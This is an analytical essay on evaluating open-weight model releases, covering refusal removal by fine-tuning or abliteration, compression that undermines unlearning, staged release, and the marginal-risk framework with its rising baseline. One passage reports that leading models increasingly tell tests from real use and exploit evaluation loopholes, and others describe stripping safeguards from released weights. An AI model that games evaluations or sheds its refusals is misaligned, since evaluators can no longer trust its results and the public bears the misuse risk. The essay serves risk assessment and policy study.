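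Some of these changes do harm by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning person who weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for ordinary work, then publishes the result. A malicious user could find that copy and use it without further editing.

Search tools and agent software can also make the same weights more dangerous, and a developer can't predict every tool that users will connect.

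Users may also find better ways to use a model's existing abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, a little more training or longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above those measured in standard tests. If someone discovers such a technique a year after release, the old test result will be too low, even though the released weights have not changed.

The developer doesn't know who will use the model. It can recruit novices for a test, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial, or experts, but it can't recruit a sample that represents everyone who will download the model.

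A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish between the two and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also argue that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains easy to jailbreak, and give DeepSeek R1 as an example. They recommend that developers decide in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

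New evaluations can warn defenders and inform the developer's next decision, but they come too late to reverse a release.

A developer can learn more before the weights are public by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest giving a small group access first and watching for unexpected uses while the developer can still change the plan. This would reveal some problems that laboratory tests miss. But a person planning a crime might not join the group, or might behave well until the weights were public.

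### Why a result may not hold for copies

The file someone downloads may be several steps removed from the one researchers tested. One person may have abliterated the original, another compressed the result, and a third merged it with a different model. Each step can change how often the model refuses, how accurate it is, or both.

The changes can make the copy less or more dangerous. Heavy compression may make a model too unreliable for a long task, while merging may add a skill the original lacked. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression undermined unlearning, so a compressed model could recover some of the dangerous knowledge it seemed to have lost. File errors like those Fafuła found can also change the results, even when the weights are the same.

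Testing every copy is hardly practical. There are thousands of them, and Casper and colleagues describe evaluating models at that scale as an unsolved technical problem. Tampering tests add to the difficulty because they require many separate attacks on each model.

Researchers could reduce the amount of testing by sampling copies from each family. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use only models' weights to reconstruct how they descend from one another. This would help identify copies whose descriptions are missing or wrong. But copies in the same family can still behave differently, so testers would have to check several before applying one result to the whole family. They would also have to report the exact file, compression level and chat template so that others can tell whether the result applies to their copy.

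### Marginal risk

The harm that a model's release adds depends on what attackers could do without it, so even a perfect measurement of the model's abilities would not show how large that harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge greater openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with existing alternatives such as closed models and other technologies.

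*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for this comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the framework's six steps, which the table applies to a hypothetical attack on small companies.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal rents servers and uses an edited model to break into small companies' networks |
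| Assess the existing risk | What the same criminal could do with ordinary hacking tools and closed models |
| Assess the existing defences | Software updates, security staff and checks by the company that rents out the servers |
| Find evidence of marginal risk | How many more intrusions succeed with the open-weight model than without it |
| Assess how hard the added risk is to defend against | Whether small companies can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them |
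| State the uncertainties and assumptions | How closely the simulated networks resemble real ones |

A compliance test is of very little use in estimating marginal risk, because it leaves out the criminal's other options and the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues examined misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and concluded that research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk. They also found that some disagreements about misuse risk arose because researchers had studied different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

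That was in 2024, but the gap remains. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

Comparing an uncensored model with the original measures only the effect of removing the refusals. To measure the effect of publishing the weights, researchers would have to compare the uncensored model with what people could use if the weights had stayed private.

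### The case for openness

Low marginal risk is a strong argument for publishing many models. If a model can only do what cheap, accessible tools already do, keeping it private prevents very little harm, because a criminal will use another model and everyone else will lose the benefits of this one. The comparison should also include unaltered open models and jailbroken closed ones, since both already help with some harmful tasks.

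Open weights have substantial benefits. Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. Open weights also help outsiders find safety problems. Che, Hossain and their colleagues could run their tampering tests without a developer's permission because the weights were public. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of Hossain's co-authors, called open-weight models essential to AI research and accountability even after the team had found that all 21 models it tested were vulnerable.

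On this view, the possibility of misuse is not enough to justify restrictions. Critics should identify a harm, show that the model makes it more likely than existing tools do, and show that the added harm outweighs the benefits. Otherwise the same objection would apply to almost any general-purpose technology.

### A baseline that rises

The main difficulty with the argument is that every release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with existing tools, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.1. The first model raises it to 2.2%, a difference its developer could reasonably call small. After ten such models the chance is 5.2%, although no developer has added more than half a percentage point. Wallace and colleagues had the same concern about gpt-oss.

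Nobody can recall published weights, so the baseline is hard to lower once it has risen. One developer's mistake can raise the baseline that the next developer uses to justify a release.

Researchers could avoid this by comparing new models with the tools available on a fixed date. That would measure the accumulated change, which matters to governments and defenders, but not how much any particular release had added, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish. A reassuring result on one measure does not imply a reassuring result on the other.

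Comparing an open model's abilities with those of closed models can also mislead. A somewhat weaker open model can still add risk if safeguards keep criminals from using the stronger closed ones. Tse and colleagues rely on this comparison when they recommend the most intensive testing and monitoring for open models more capable than the best closed ones.

Supporters of openness can reply that the baseline will rise anyway, because another developer will soon publish a similar model. If so, withholding a model gives defenders only a little more time, and any effective limit would have to apply to many developers at once. This argument is most convincing when comparable weights are already public. It is much weaker for a model clearly ahead of every other open release, because releasing that model would itself raise the baseline.
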